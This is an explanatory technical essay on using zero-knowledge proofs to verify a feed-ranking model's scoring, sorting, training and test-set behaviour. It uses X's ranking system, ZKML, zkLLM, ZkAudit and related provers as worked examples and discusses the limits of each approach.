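Proof systems calculate in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p (one in recent use is 2,130,706,433). Results wrap around at p, as hours do on a clock. This field has no decimals, so the prover multiplies every value by a fixed scale and rounds. In one of Kang's example runs, the scale was 512, and an output of −10.375 became −5,312. The field has no negative numbers either, so −5,312 becomes p − 5,312.

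Multiplying two scaled numbers squares the scale, so the prover then has to divide and round again. To prove that b divided by a is c, it shows that b = c × a + r, where the remainder r lies between 0 and a − 1.

Wrapping around also makes fraud possible, because a result that is wrong by exactly p satisfies the same equations as the right one. Solberg (2026), describing the language-model prover *Sable*, notes that a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2^29, about a quarter of the prime above. The proof must therefore include limits that keep every value too small to wrap.

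The choice of scale matters a great deal for a ranking formula because the formula multiplies tiny probabilities by large weights. In the two-post example, each post has a 0.0001 chance of being reported. At a scale of 512, this rounds to zero and the penalty disappears. If post B's chance were 0.0005 instead, the declared formula would give B 0.103 points and rank it below A, which has 0.1166. The rounded version would omit both penalties and still rank B first. A scale of about a million would keep the error in the report term to roughly 0.0001 points.

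### Writing the model as a circuit

*ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler of the same name that lays a model out as a grid of cells, each holding one field element. The circuit is a set of constraints on the grid. Some require a polynomial equation to hold within a row, some require two cells to be equal, and some require the cells of a row to appear together in a table.

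Take a dot product, the basic operation of a neural network, which multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results. One row holds the inputs x, the weights y and the result z, with the constraint

z − (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) = 0

An equality constraint then carries z to the row where the next layer uses it. The prover runs the model to fill the grid with values, which are called the witness. The verifier needs the constraints but not the witness. Since the constraints follow the model's architecture, ZKML requires the platform to reveal the architecture, though not the weights. X already publishes its architecture, so it would not have to disclose anything more about it.

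The same operation can be written as several circuits that require very different amounts of computation to prove. To replace a negative number with zero, for example, the compiler can split the number into bits, which takes many cells, or look up the answer in a large table. The table is more efficient only if the model uses it often. Chen and colleagues found that such choices can change the proving time by a factor of up to 24.

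### Proving a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. ZKML can check the result with Freivalds' 1977 algorithm, which tests whether C = AB by picking a random vector r and comparing Cr with A(Br). This check takes about three million multiplications.

Most later systems for large models use the sumcheck protocol instead. Suppose the prover claims that A times B is C:

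```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The verifier could check the four entries of C separately. It is cheaper to blend them with random numbers and check the blend:

1. The verifier picks 2 for the rows and 3 for the columns. Blending A's rows means taking (1 − 2) times the top row plus 2 times the bottom row, which gives (5, 6). Blending B's columns in the same way with 3 gives (8, 10). Blending C both ways gives 100. If C is correct, 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 must also equal 100.
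2. The prover turns the two terms of this sum into one polynomial. It replaces the pair (5, 6) with the line 5 + t, which is 5 at t = 0 and 6 at t = 1, and the pair (8, 10) with 8 + 2t. The product is g(t) = 40 + 18t + 2t². The prover sends g, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier picks another random number, 4, and computes g(4) = 144. The prover then shows, using its commitments to A and B, that the two lines have the values 9 and 16 at that point. The verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

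Suppose the prover changes the top left entry of C from 19 to 20. The blend of C rises to 102, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 41 + 18t + 2t². This polynomial passes the second step, because 41 + 61 = 102. But at t = 4 it gives 145, while the committed matrices still give 144. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the fraud succeeds only if the verifier draws one of those points or drew an unlucky blend at the start. Real systems draw from so many numbers that the chance is negligible.

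Larger matrices need only a few more rounds because each round halves the number of terms. A sum of 1,024 terms takes ten rounds. Most sumcheck provers then link the layers with a method called GKR. They start from a claim about the model's output, turn it into a claim about the previous layer, and continue back to the inputs and weights.

To fit this exchange into a single message, the prover computes each random number by hashing the messages it has sent so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. *zkComposer* warns that this is sound only if the hash covers every earlier message, since otherwise a prover could change a message after seeing the random number.

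Each blended value gives the verifier an equation about hidden numbers, so the exchange is not yet zero-knowledge. To prevent this leak, the prover adds random polynomials that disguise the values at the points the verifier sees but leave the matrix entries unchanged.

### Non-linear functions as table lookups

Between matrix products, models apply functions that a short polynomial cannot compute exactly, such as the sigmoid, which turns a raw score into a probability. The prover puts every allowed input-output pair into a table, then proves that each pair the model used is in the table. A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows.

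LogUp, a widely used method, does this with fractions. Suppose a table contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model looked up 3 twice and 4 once. The prover commits to those counts, and the verifier tests this equation at a random Z:

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 4) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 4)

The left side has a term for each lookup, and the right side has a term for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times it was looked up. If the model had used 7, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 7), and no set of counts could produce that term on the right. When the table holds input-output pairs, the prover first combines each pair into one number using a random multiplier.

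The method fails if the number of lookups reaches p, because p copies of the same false lookup add up to zero in the field. Solberg encountered this limit. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), so Sable divides the lookups into groups smaller than p.

### Binding the calculation to the commitment

So far, the proof shows only that some set of weights gives the output. To show that these are the committed weights, the prover has to open the commitment at the random point where the sumcheck ended.

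Proving that the weights match an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the model file would take a great deal of computation. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, puts one SHA-256 step inside a circuit at about 25,000 constraints. Each step handles 64 bytes, so a model with 48.1 million weights of four bytes each would need about 75 billion constraints. Provers instead use polynomial commitments, which let them prove the value of one random linear combination of the weights directly. Some of these commitments are Merkle roots computed over an encoded copy of the weights. The platform could put such a root in the model's leaf of the tree it logs for each deployment. The verifier would then have to check that the commitment in the proof matches the one in the log, because otherwise a proof about some other model would pass.

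### The proved model is not quite the served one

Platforms normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, but the proof covers a version that uses integers. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, a language model, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Chen and colleagues found much smaller effects in three image classifiers, whose accuracy changed by at most 0.01 percentage points, but they did not run an accuracy test on Twitter's model. Neither result shows how often rounding would change the order of a feed, which would depend on how many posts have nearly equal scores.

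The cleanest solution is to serve users the same rounded, whole-number model that the proof covers. If a platform serves the original model but proves the rounded one, the proof doesn't show how the feed users received was ranked.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes keeping the floating-point model. The provider commits to the values it computed, and the proof checks a random sample of them against limits on each result's rounding error. This brings the proof closer to the computation that ran but weakens the guarantee. Under the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass.

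### What a feed needs beyond a classifier

A recommender first looks up each identifier, such as an account number, in an embedding table, where each row is a list of numbers representing one identifier. These tables can contain far more weights than the rest of the model. A server can read a row easily, but the prover has to show that the row came from the committed table without revealing which row it was. Chen and colleagues proved a small version of DLRM, a recommender design from Facebook's researchers, in 34.4 seconds. That version had only 764,300 parameters, so the test gives little idea of how much computation a proof would need at a platform's scale.

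A platform can prove such a read by checking a Merkle path inside the circuit. A table with a billion rows needs 30 hashes per read, or about 750,000 constraints at Wang's figure for SHA-256, though some hash functions designed for circuits need far fewer. The platform can also use a lookup argument over the whole table. The computation this requires grows with both the size of the table and the number of reads, so it suits a platform that proves many reads at once.

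Batching may also help with the rest of the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that, during fine-tuning, the overhead of opening the commitment to a model's fixed weights stayed almost constant as the input grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens. If the same holds for feeds, a platform could open the weights once for several hundred candidates instead of once for each.

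The weighted sum adds little work. In the two-post example, let the prover count probabilities in units of 1/10,000 and formula weights in tenths. The calculation is then exact:

| Post | Like | Reply | Copied link | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 1,000 | 50 × 100 | 200 × 20 | −2,340 × 1 | 11,660 |
| B | 5 × 600 | 50 × 300 | 200 × 20 | −2,340 × 1 | 19,660 |

Dividing by 100,000 gives the earlier scores, 0.1166 and 0.1966. Each row is a dot product and takes one constraint. The formula's weights come from their own leaf in the committed tree, so they can stay hidden.

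The platform now claims that the feed, B then A, is the candidate list in order of score. Sorting inside a circuit would be slow, so the platform sorts outside it and proves two facts about the result.

A permutation check shows that the two lists contain the same posts. Let A have the tag 1 and B the tag 2, and let the random multiplier be 7. Adding 7 times the tag to each score gives 11,667 for A and 19,674 for B. The verifier then picks a random number, say 20,000, subtracts each value from it and multiplies the differences:

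(20,000 − 11,667) × (20,000 − 19,674) = 8,333 × 326 = 2,716,558

The order of the posts does not affect the product, so the candidate list and the feed must have the same product. If the platform replaced A with an advertisement with the same score and tag 3, the feed's product would be 8,319 × 326 = 2,711,994, and the check would fail.

Comparisons then show that no post has a higher score than the one above it. "Higher" has no natural meaning in a field, because −1 is the same as p − 1, the largest element. The prover instead subtracts each score from the one above and shows that the difference appears in a table of small numbers. For B above A, the difference is 8,000, which is in a table running from 0 to 65,535. For A above B, it would be −8,000, which the field represents as 2,130,698,433, far outside the table. (The proof must also limit the scores, so that no false difference can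 wrap around into the table.)

These checks would catch the earlier hypothetical discrepancy, in which X publishes a reply weight of 5 and its servers use 0.5. The servers would rank A first, but the published weights give B the higher score, so X could not produce a valid proof of the servers' order under those weights.

A feed usually shows only the best few dozen of several hundred candidates, so the platform doesn't need to prove the order of the rest. It sorts the posts it shows and proves that no other candidate scored higher than the last one shown. Sable includes a similar step for one of the models it proves, which sends each token to the 8 highest-scoring of 128 specialized sub-networks, with a fixed rule that breaks ties in favour of the lower index. A feed needs a tie rule too, or the platform could choose freely among posts with equal scores.

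The adjustments X makes after the weighted sum also need circuits. Its discount for an author with several posts depends on how many of that author's posts already rank higher, so the circuit has to count them. ZKML writes out every repetition of a loop and cannot handle loops of variable length, so the platform would have to fix a maximum number of candidates in advance.

### Twitter's ranking model in 2023

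Kang's group published its demonstration on 17 April 2023, shortly after Twitter released its code. It used ZKML to prove runs of the "heavy ranker", the large model that predicted reactions to each post, and posted three ready-made proofs with the software to check them. Checking a proof took 8.4 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop. The public outputs were the predicted probabilities of different reactions.

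Without Twitter's weights, the group could prove only the execution of a model with the same architecture, not that of the live model. Weiss (2023) obscured this distinction in *These researchers are terrified of A.I*, the Fortune report on the demonstration, by writing that Kang could prove Twitter's algorithm had run without manipulation. Only Twitter could have proved that, by committing to its live model and producing the proofs itself.

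Kang also suggested that a user who suspected Twitter of burying a post could ask for proofs of that post's score and of the scores in the timeline, then compare them. Kang acknowledged that other parts of the system, such as candidate selection, would need their own proofs.

The ZKML paper, which followed at the EuroSys conference in 2024, reports measurements for a model of the same kind with 48.1 million parameters. The prover ran on a rented server with 32 processor threads and 256 GB of memory.

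| Type of commitment | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a trusted setup | 358.7 s | 6,816 bytes | 22.41 ms |
| Without one | 364.9 s | 8,448 bytes | 2.28 s |

A trusted setup is a one-time ceremony in which participants create public parameters from secret random numbers and then delete the secrets. Anyone who obtained all the secrets could forge proofs. More than 75 people contributed to the setup that ZKML uses, and one honest participant is enough to make it safe.

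The six minutes appear to cover a single post. The paper reports 96.2 million arithmetic operations for the model, exactly two per parameter, which is what scoring one post would take. The result also leaves out the weighted sum and the sorting. Still, it showed that a prover could handle a ranking model of realistic size, when earlier systems had managed only small image classifiers.

### How the provers have changed since

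ZKML fits every model into a general-purpose grid. zkLLM, published in 2024, instead runs sumcheck directly on the model's matrices. It uses a separate lookup argument for non-linear functions and a special protocol for attention, the step in which a transformer relates the parts of its input to each other. According to Solberg, this made proofs feasible for models with up to 13 billion parameters, about 270 times as many as the Twitter model.

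Long chains of layers remained a problem because a GKR prover handles them one after another. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reduced the depth of the circuit by merging the calculations of many model layers into one circuit layer. Another 2025 system, zkPyTorch, applied ZKML's compiler approach to models written in PyTorch, the most common toolkit for building them. The evidence for its performance is thin. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model but notes that the preprint behind this figure does not describe the experimental setup.

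Wang's NanoZK, first presented in March 2026, proves each layer of the model separately. The prover commits to the values that pass between layers and links the commitments in a chain of SHA-256 hashes. It computes these hashes outside the circuit because hashing inside it would take more computation. The verifier checks that each layer's input matches the previous layer's output, and a Merkle root ties all the layers to the same model. Wang measured complete transformer blocks only up to a width of 128, so the results for GPT-2, whose blocks are 768 wide, are partly projections.

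*zkComposer* (July 2026) splits the model into groups of layers and can also split the input text. Neighbouring proofs share one commitment to the values at their boundary, so the prover cannot end one proof with certain values and start the next with different ones. Each extra use of a shared commitment reveals another combination of the committed values, so the prover adds enough randomness to mask all the combinations. Splitting lets the platform make the proofs in parallel or, on a machine with little memory, one at a time. *zkComposer* reports that zkGPT stopped getting faster beyond 16 processor threads. Splitting also produces a growing number of proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) addresses this by proving that the earlier proofs are valid, which keeps the final proof at a constant size.

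These later papers tested language models and image classifiers rather than feeds. Their methods should suit X's system well, because its model scores each post independently. X could prove the posts' scores in parallel, commit to each score, and reuse those commitments in one small proof that the posts were sorted correctly.

The newest provers, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, both from 2026, define the whole-number model exactly, including each rounding step. They work in fields of 31 and 64 bits, whereas zkLLM and zkGPT use numbers of around 256 bits, which processors must handle in several pieces. Sable's smaller numbers are faster to multiply, but they leave much less room before values wrap around.

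### What the verifier learns

In Kang's design, the user receives the commitment, the input features for each post and the predicted probabilities. The weights and all intermediate values stay hidden. A platform could also hide the features and probabilities behind commitments and reveal only the order of the feed, but users would then need some other assurance that the features were genuine.

The public outputs can still give hidden weights away. Suppose X kept its formula secret but published the predicted probabilities and final score of every post. Post A would give outsiders this equation:

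0.10 × like + 0.01 × reply + 0.002 × link + 0.0001 × report = 0.1166

Four posts with different enough predictions would reveal all four weights, even if every proof were perfectly zero-knowledge. Publishing only the order reveals less, because each pair of posts gives an inequality instead of an equation, but thousands of feeds would gradually narrow down the ratios between the weights. The trained model can also leak, because a competitor who collects enough inputs and predictions can train another model to imitate it.

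Proofs without zero knowledge can reveal the model. Sable has no masking, and every proof reveals a random part of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all the weights, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg notes that each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. A platform would have to count the batches and make a new commitment before it reached the limit.

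A failed proof can leak information. Song points out that an honest provider cannot prove the output it served when a floating-point model and its whole-number copy disagree, and that whether they disagree depends on hidden values. On a feed, a failed proof would suggest that two posts had almost the same score. Someone who could send the system many slightly different inputs and see which proofs failed could use those near-ties to learn about the model.

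## Proving how the model was trained

In the two-post example, X's model gives post B a 3% chance of a reply. A proof of the scoring claim shows that the committed weights turned the inputs into the number 0.03, but not that 0.03 is the chance of a reply. If engineers had trained that output to predict long viewing times and kept the name "reply", every scoring proof would still be valid, and the formula would award 5 points for long viewing times instead of replies.

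What an output predicts depends on the training data and the loss. The training claim comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "optimizes", because training searches for weights with a low loss, while a server only sorts items. The training claim is also much harder to prove. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that a training run is long, often involves random choices, and is orders of magnitude more complex than one prediction. Each training step also depends on the ones before it.

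### One training step as a statement

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Take a toy model that predicts whether a user will like a post by multiplying one input, x, by one weight, w. The label y is 1 if the user liked the post and 0 if not, and the loss is the squared error, (wx − y)². For an example with x = 2 and y = 1, a step from w = 0.3 looks like this:

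```
prediction   0.3 × 2 = 0.6
loss         (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16
gradient     2 × (0.6 − 1) × 2 = −1.6
new weight   0.3 − 0.05 × (−1.6) = 0.38
```

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as the weight rises. Here it is negative, so raising the weight lowers the loss. The learning rate, 0.05, controls how much the weight changes. With the new weight, the prediction is 0.76 and the loss falls to 0.058.

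To prove this step, the platform publishes the loss formula, the learning rate, and commitments to the dataset, the old weight and the new weight. The platform then proves that it knows an example in the committed dataset, and an old and a new weight that match their commitments, such that the new weight equals the old one minus 0.05 times the gradient. The example and both weights stay hidden. If the platform had secretly changed the label to 0, the step would have given 0.18. If it had used the absolute error as its loss, the step would have given 0.40. Neither number satisfies the equation, so neither would have a valid proof.

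A real network has many layers and learns from a batch of examples at a time. Its circuit contains a forward pass, which computes the predictions and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient for every weight. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues observe that the backward pass often has much the same structure as the forward pass, so the methods for proving predictions also apply to it. The circuit in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) also compares the loss with a declared threshold and stops training once the loss no longer exceeds it.

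Rounding causes more trouble in training than in prediction because the changes to the weights are so small. At a scale of 4,096, a change of 0.0001 to a weight becomes 0.41 and rounds to zero, so the model learns nothing from it. At a scale of 8,192, it becomes 0.82 and rounds to 1. Earlier circuits always rounded down, which lowered the accuracy of three image classifiers by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points in tests by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues. Their circuits round to the nearest whole number instead. A larger scale preserves more of the small changes but needs larger lookup tables. Proving one training step of their small recommender took 3.2 seconds at a scale of 2,048 and 23.8 seconds at 16,384.

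### From one step to a whole run

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formally defined the proof of training. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact version of the statement to be proved. Commitments to the model and the data are public. The prover shows that it knows a model M and a dataset D that match these commitments, and that M = Train(D), where Train is a public algorithm.

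A platform can prove this statement one training step at a time. The proof of step 1 links the starting weights to a commitment c₁, the proof of step 2 links c₁ to c₂, and so on to the final model. The verifier checks that each proof starts from the commitment where the previous one ended, so the platform cannot substitute different weights between steps. A cheating trainer needs only one false step to pass, so a longer run gives it more chances. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that a run of millions of steps lowers the security level by about 25 bits, from the 128 bits of their proof system to just over 100.

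Kaizen, a system presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), avoids the tedium of checking millions of separate proofs. Each new proof covers the latest training step and also shows that the previous proof was valid, so checking the last proof verifies the whole run. That proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps. The trainer also does not have to fix the number of steps in advance, which would suit a recommender that is trained continuously.

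The verifier has to know which algorithm the proof is about. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training therefore do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. This is partly an advantage when the goal is to prove a declared objective, because a platform that keeps its loss function secret has disclosed very little about what it optimizes.

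### ZkAudit's two stages

ZkAudit, the system that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published in 2024, is an early design that covers both training and later questions about the model. In the training stage, the platform does the following:

1. It commits to every training example separately, sorts the commitments and publishes them.
2. It uses public randomness to fix the order in which the model will see the examples.
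3. It trains the model and makes a proof for each batch, in that order.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

The random order prevents a trainer from using the order of the examples to produce a model that behaves abnormally on particular inputs in a way that outsiders cannot detect.

In the audit stage, the platform runs an auditor's test and proves that it ran the test correctly. The test can be any function of the data and the weights, such as a search for copyrighted images in the training set. The proof also shows that the weights match the commitment from the training stage, so the platform cannot train one model and submit another to the audit. The platform can refuse a test that would expose its secrets, such as one that outputs the training data.

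### Auditing a film recommender

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, for their recommender test. The training set had 900,188 ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. Their model represents each user and film by 100 numbers and passes them through two small layers to predict a rating. It has about a million weights. The loss was the mean squared error between predicted and actual ratings. At a scale of 8,192, the model predicted as accurately as one trained in ordinary decimal arithmetic. Three image classifiers lost 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

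The censorship audit is for someone who suspects a platform of suppressing an item. The platform proves where the committed model ranks the item among a random sample of others. If the model ranks it in the top tenth but hardly anyone sees it, the cause must lie outside the model, such as in a filter. If the model has learned to score the item low, the audit will only confirm the low rank.

The sample size follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an estimate from random samples:

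n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With δ at 10%, limiting the error to 5 percentage points requires 600 samples, and limiting it to 1 point requires 14,979. The researchers used these sample sizes, which cost $0.42 and $10.59. The actual errors were smaller, at 1.1 and 0.1 points.

A counterfactual audit asks how the recommendations would have differed if the platform had trained on other data or with other settings. The platform has to train the model twice and prove both runs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the total cost at $8,456, and compared this with the $13 million that an average S&P 500 company pays for its financial audit. They ran the training in full but estimated the cost of the proofs from measurements of single steps. At their price of $1.286 an hour, this total covers about 6,600 hours, or nine months on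 one machine, although a platform could prove different steps on different machines.

The comparison with a financial audit makes the method look more affordable than it would be on a real platform, because MovieLens is tiny. Each run of the audit cost roughly half a cent per rating. At that rate, $13 million would cover two runs on 1.4 billion reactions, which is fewer than five reactions per user on a platform with 300 million users. A real ranking model is also far larger than the one in the audit. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expected folding, which combines repeated computations before proving them, to cut the cost at least tenfold, but they had not built it.

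### Larger models and a way around training

Other researchers have since proved training steps for much larger models, mostly by restricting what the training may change. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes an existing language model and trains only small matrices added to it. It proves the forward pass, backward pass and update for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving one step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments. At those speeds, proving 10,000 steps would take one to three months on one graphics card. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds rules about the data. Its proof fails if the trainer uses a forbidden example, skips an update, changes a setting or breaks a declared quota.

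Melissaris and colleagues prove training for XGBoost, a method that builds a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They save work by checking the finished trees instead of rebuilding them. The proof shows, for instance, that every branch splits the data the way that improves the fit most. With 100 trees, the proof took 19 to 53 minutes over a fast local network. The verifier has to stay online throughout, and it and the prover exchange 52 to 154 gigabytes.

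*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, proves a finished language model's loss and does not prove the training run, although its title suggests that it does. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that text. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer cannot tune the model to the auditor's choice. A proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. These times are sums of separate measurements of the model's operations. Committing to one of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the trainer does this only once per model.

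| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* (2023) | 8-layer network, 10 million parameters | One update on 64 examples | Under 1 s |
| ZkAudit (2024) | Recommender, about 1 million | One update on one rating | 3.2–23.8 s |
| Kaizen (2024) | Image classifier, 10 million | One update on 16 examples, and all earlier updates | 22 min |
| zkLoRA (2025) | Language models, 3–13 billion | One fine-tuning update on one example | 122–249 s, plus commitments |
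| ZKBoost (2026) | 100 decision trees | The whole training run | 19–53 min |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language models, 1.1–13 billion | Loss on 512 tokens, no training | 41–131 s, plus commitments |

The times were measured on different hardware, so they can be compared only by order of magnitude. A later version of Kaizen cut its time from 22 minutes to about 15. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also note that zkDL and Kaizen did not implement softmax, the function that turns a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities, and so trained classifiers on squared error. A platform that declares a different loss would need a proof system that supports it.

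The figure for zkLLMPoT is low because it proves a narrower statement, the model's loss on the auditor's text. A platform that had secretly left out everyone under 25, as in the earlier example, could still give a valid proof of that loss. Results on one kind of text may also not carry over to another. In published experiments that *zkLLMPoT* cites, further training on biomedical papers lowered a model's loss on such papers from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised its loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63.

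### Running a procedure and reaching an optimum

A proof of training shows that the platform ran a stated procedure to reduce its declared loss, and a loss threshold adds that the loss fell to a stated level. Neither shows that the loss is as low as it could be. A platform could train for ten steps and validly prove all ten, yet the model may be hardly better than its random starting point. Even a long run of gradient descent usually ends at weights that are good but not the best possible, and for a deep network nobody can normally tell how far they are from the best.

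For simpler models, a platform can prove something closer to optimality. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, skip the training steps and prove that the finished weights w lie close to the best weights w\*. They use the fact that the gradient is zero at the minimum. If the loss curves upward everywhere and includes a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights, then

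‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ‖gradient at w‖ / λ

In the toy example, a penalty with λ = 1 makes the gradient 9w − 4, which is zero at the best weight, w\* = 0.444. At w = 0.38 the gradient is −0.58, so the bound implies that the weight is within 0.58 of w\*. The bound is loose here, since the true distance is 0.064, but it shrinks to zero with the gradient, and the prover can compute it without knowing w\*.

Tan and colleagues proved distances below 0.01 for logistic regression, a simple model that predicts yes-or-no outcomes. The proofs took from 13 minutes to 4.9 hours on datasets of about 30,000 to a million rows, regardless of how long training lasted. The method needs a loss with a single valley. Some neural networks can meet this condition if their designers reformulate the training problem. But the experiments covered only simple models, so the method does not yet extend to a ranking model such as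 X's.

### Choosing among honest runs

A trainer can also follow the declared procedure many times and keep the model it likes best. Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the data, so a different seed gives a different model. Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 logistic regression models on each of five datasets, changing only the seed. Between 1.5% and 13.5% of a reference model's confident predictions flipped in at least one of the 1,000 models. A trainer who wanted to flip a particular prediction could choose a seed that flips it and then honestly prove that training run.

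A platform could train a hundred feed-ranking models on the declared loss, compare them in ordinary A/B tests and deploy the one that sells the most advertising. Each training run would have optimized the declared loss, but the company would have optimized revenue through its choice of model.

Each way of taking the choice of seed away from the trainer has a drawback. An auditor could supply the seed, but the platform cannot retrain its model for every new auditor. The platform could instead derive the seed by hashing its commitment to the data, but the commitment contains a random string, and the trainer can try different strings until it gets a seed it likes. ZkAudit's option of taking the random order from the root of the committed dataset appears to share this weakness. Hashing the data itself would prevent this, but the trainer would then have to prove in zero knowledge that the hash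 matches the committed data, which adds a lot of computation.

A random beacon, a public service that publishes unpredictable numbers on a schedule, avoids these problems but requires relying on an outside party. A platform could record each run in a transparency log before the run starts, then take the seed from the beacon's next number. If the platform started a hundred runs and deployed one, an auditor would see that in the log and could ask how it chose. Staff could still use unrecorded runs to decide which data and settings to declare.

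### What the labels and data mean

A proof of training does not check what the labels measure. Suppose a platform declares that its model predicts satisfaction, but its engineers fill the "satisfied" column with a 1 whenever a user clicks. The proof would still pass, because the gradient steps are correct, the data match the commitment and the loss is the declared one. ZKBoost's circuit checks the labels, but only to confirm that each is 0 or 1. MovieLens avoids much of this difficulty because its labels are ratings that people gave to films, whereas most labels in a feed are indirect signs of what people wanted.

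The platform can narrow the gap by also proving how it made the labels. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest combining ZkAudit with proofs of database queries and of the preprocessing that turns raw records into inputs. An auditor could then establish that the label "satisfied" means the user clicked or, in a better system, answered yes to a survey question. More cryptography cannot establish whether either one measures satisfaction, because that is a question about people.

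The raw records may be false. ZkAudit does not protect against data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data, and a platform could also commit to reactions it had invented. To prevent this, each user's app could sign the user's reactions with a key that the platform does not hold, and the training circuit could check the signatures. This would work only if the platform could not create fake users with their own keys, and clicks from bots would still carry valid signatures.

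Signatures also don't reveal missing records. A platform that left out everyone under 25 could still show a valid signature for every reaction it used. Users could detect the omission by asking for proof that their own reactions are in the committed dataset. Each proof would be a short Merkle path, like those that open a file in the deployment tree. A declared quota, of the kind that *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* enforces, could also require a minimum share of examples from each age group, but it would work only if the ages in the data are correct.

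The timing of the commitment also matters, because a platform that commits after training can pick whichever dataset gave the most convenient model. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that AI developers commit to the training specification, data and starting weights before a run begins, commit to intermediate results during the run, and prove randomly chosen steps on demand. Devices on the network between the machines would record the traffic, so that a developer could not invent consistent commitments for a run that never took place. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, but they have not built it, and they list proving the backward pass at a non-trivial scale among the open problems.

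This plan is harder to apply to a feed's model because much of the training data does not exist when training starts. The platform would have to commit to each new batch of user reactions before training on it, then prove the update. ByteDance's recommender copied newly trained weights to its servers about once a minute, while Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 examples.

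## Certifying a model's behaviour on test data

A platform that retrains its model faster than it can prove each training run could instead prove how the finished model behaves. It would run the model on a set of test sessions and prove that the results meet a declared standard, such as a low rate of posts that users regret seeing. The platform can keep its formula and training method secret, and outsiders may find such a standard easier to judge than a list of weights.

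### The statement to prove

The platform commits to its model as before, but the public part of the statement now includes test data and a pass mark:

```
public    commitment c, test set S, metric m, threshold t
private   model h, random string r
claim     c = commit(h, r)   and   m(h, S) < t
```

Luck and colleagues fit a broad class of published audit systems into this form, sometimes with a commitment to the training data as well.

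For a feed, the standard might be that predicted regret in the top ten averages below 0.1 across 10,000 test sessions. A session is one request for a feed, with the user's history and the candidates available then. Predicted regret is the predicted chance that the user will later wish they had not seen a post. For each session, the circuit scores the candidates, proves which ten rank highest and adds up their predicted regrets. A session with a total of 1.2 averages 0.12 per post. The 10,000 sessions contain 100,000 top-ten posts, so the total across all sessions must be below 10,000.

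The metric relies on predictions because nobody has asked users about posts that the old system never showed them. A separate model has to make these predictions, and if the platform owns that model, the platform is evaluating its own system. An auditor could instead train a model on survey answers.

A platform can also meet a regret threshold of 0.1 without trying to minimize regret. For example, a model trained to sell advertising might have an average regret of 0.09 when another model could have reached 0.04. The certificate would support the claim that average regret is below 0.1, but not that the platform optimizes for low regret.

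The size of the test set matters because every prediction needs a proof. With 500 candidates per session, 10,000 sessions require five million predictions. Chen and colleagues needed six minutes to prove one run of their Twitter-style model. At that rate, a single server would take 57 years.

### Proving a benchmark score

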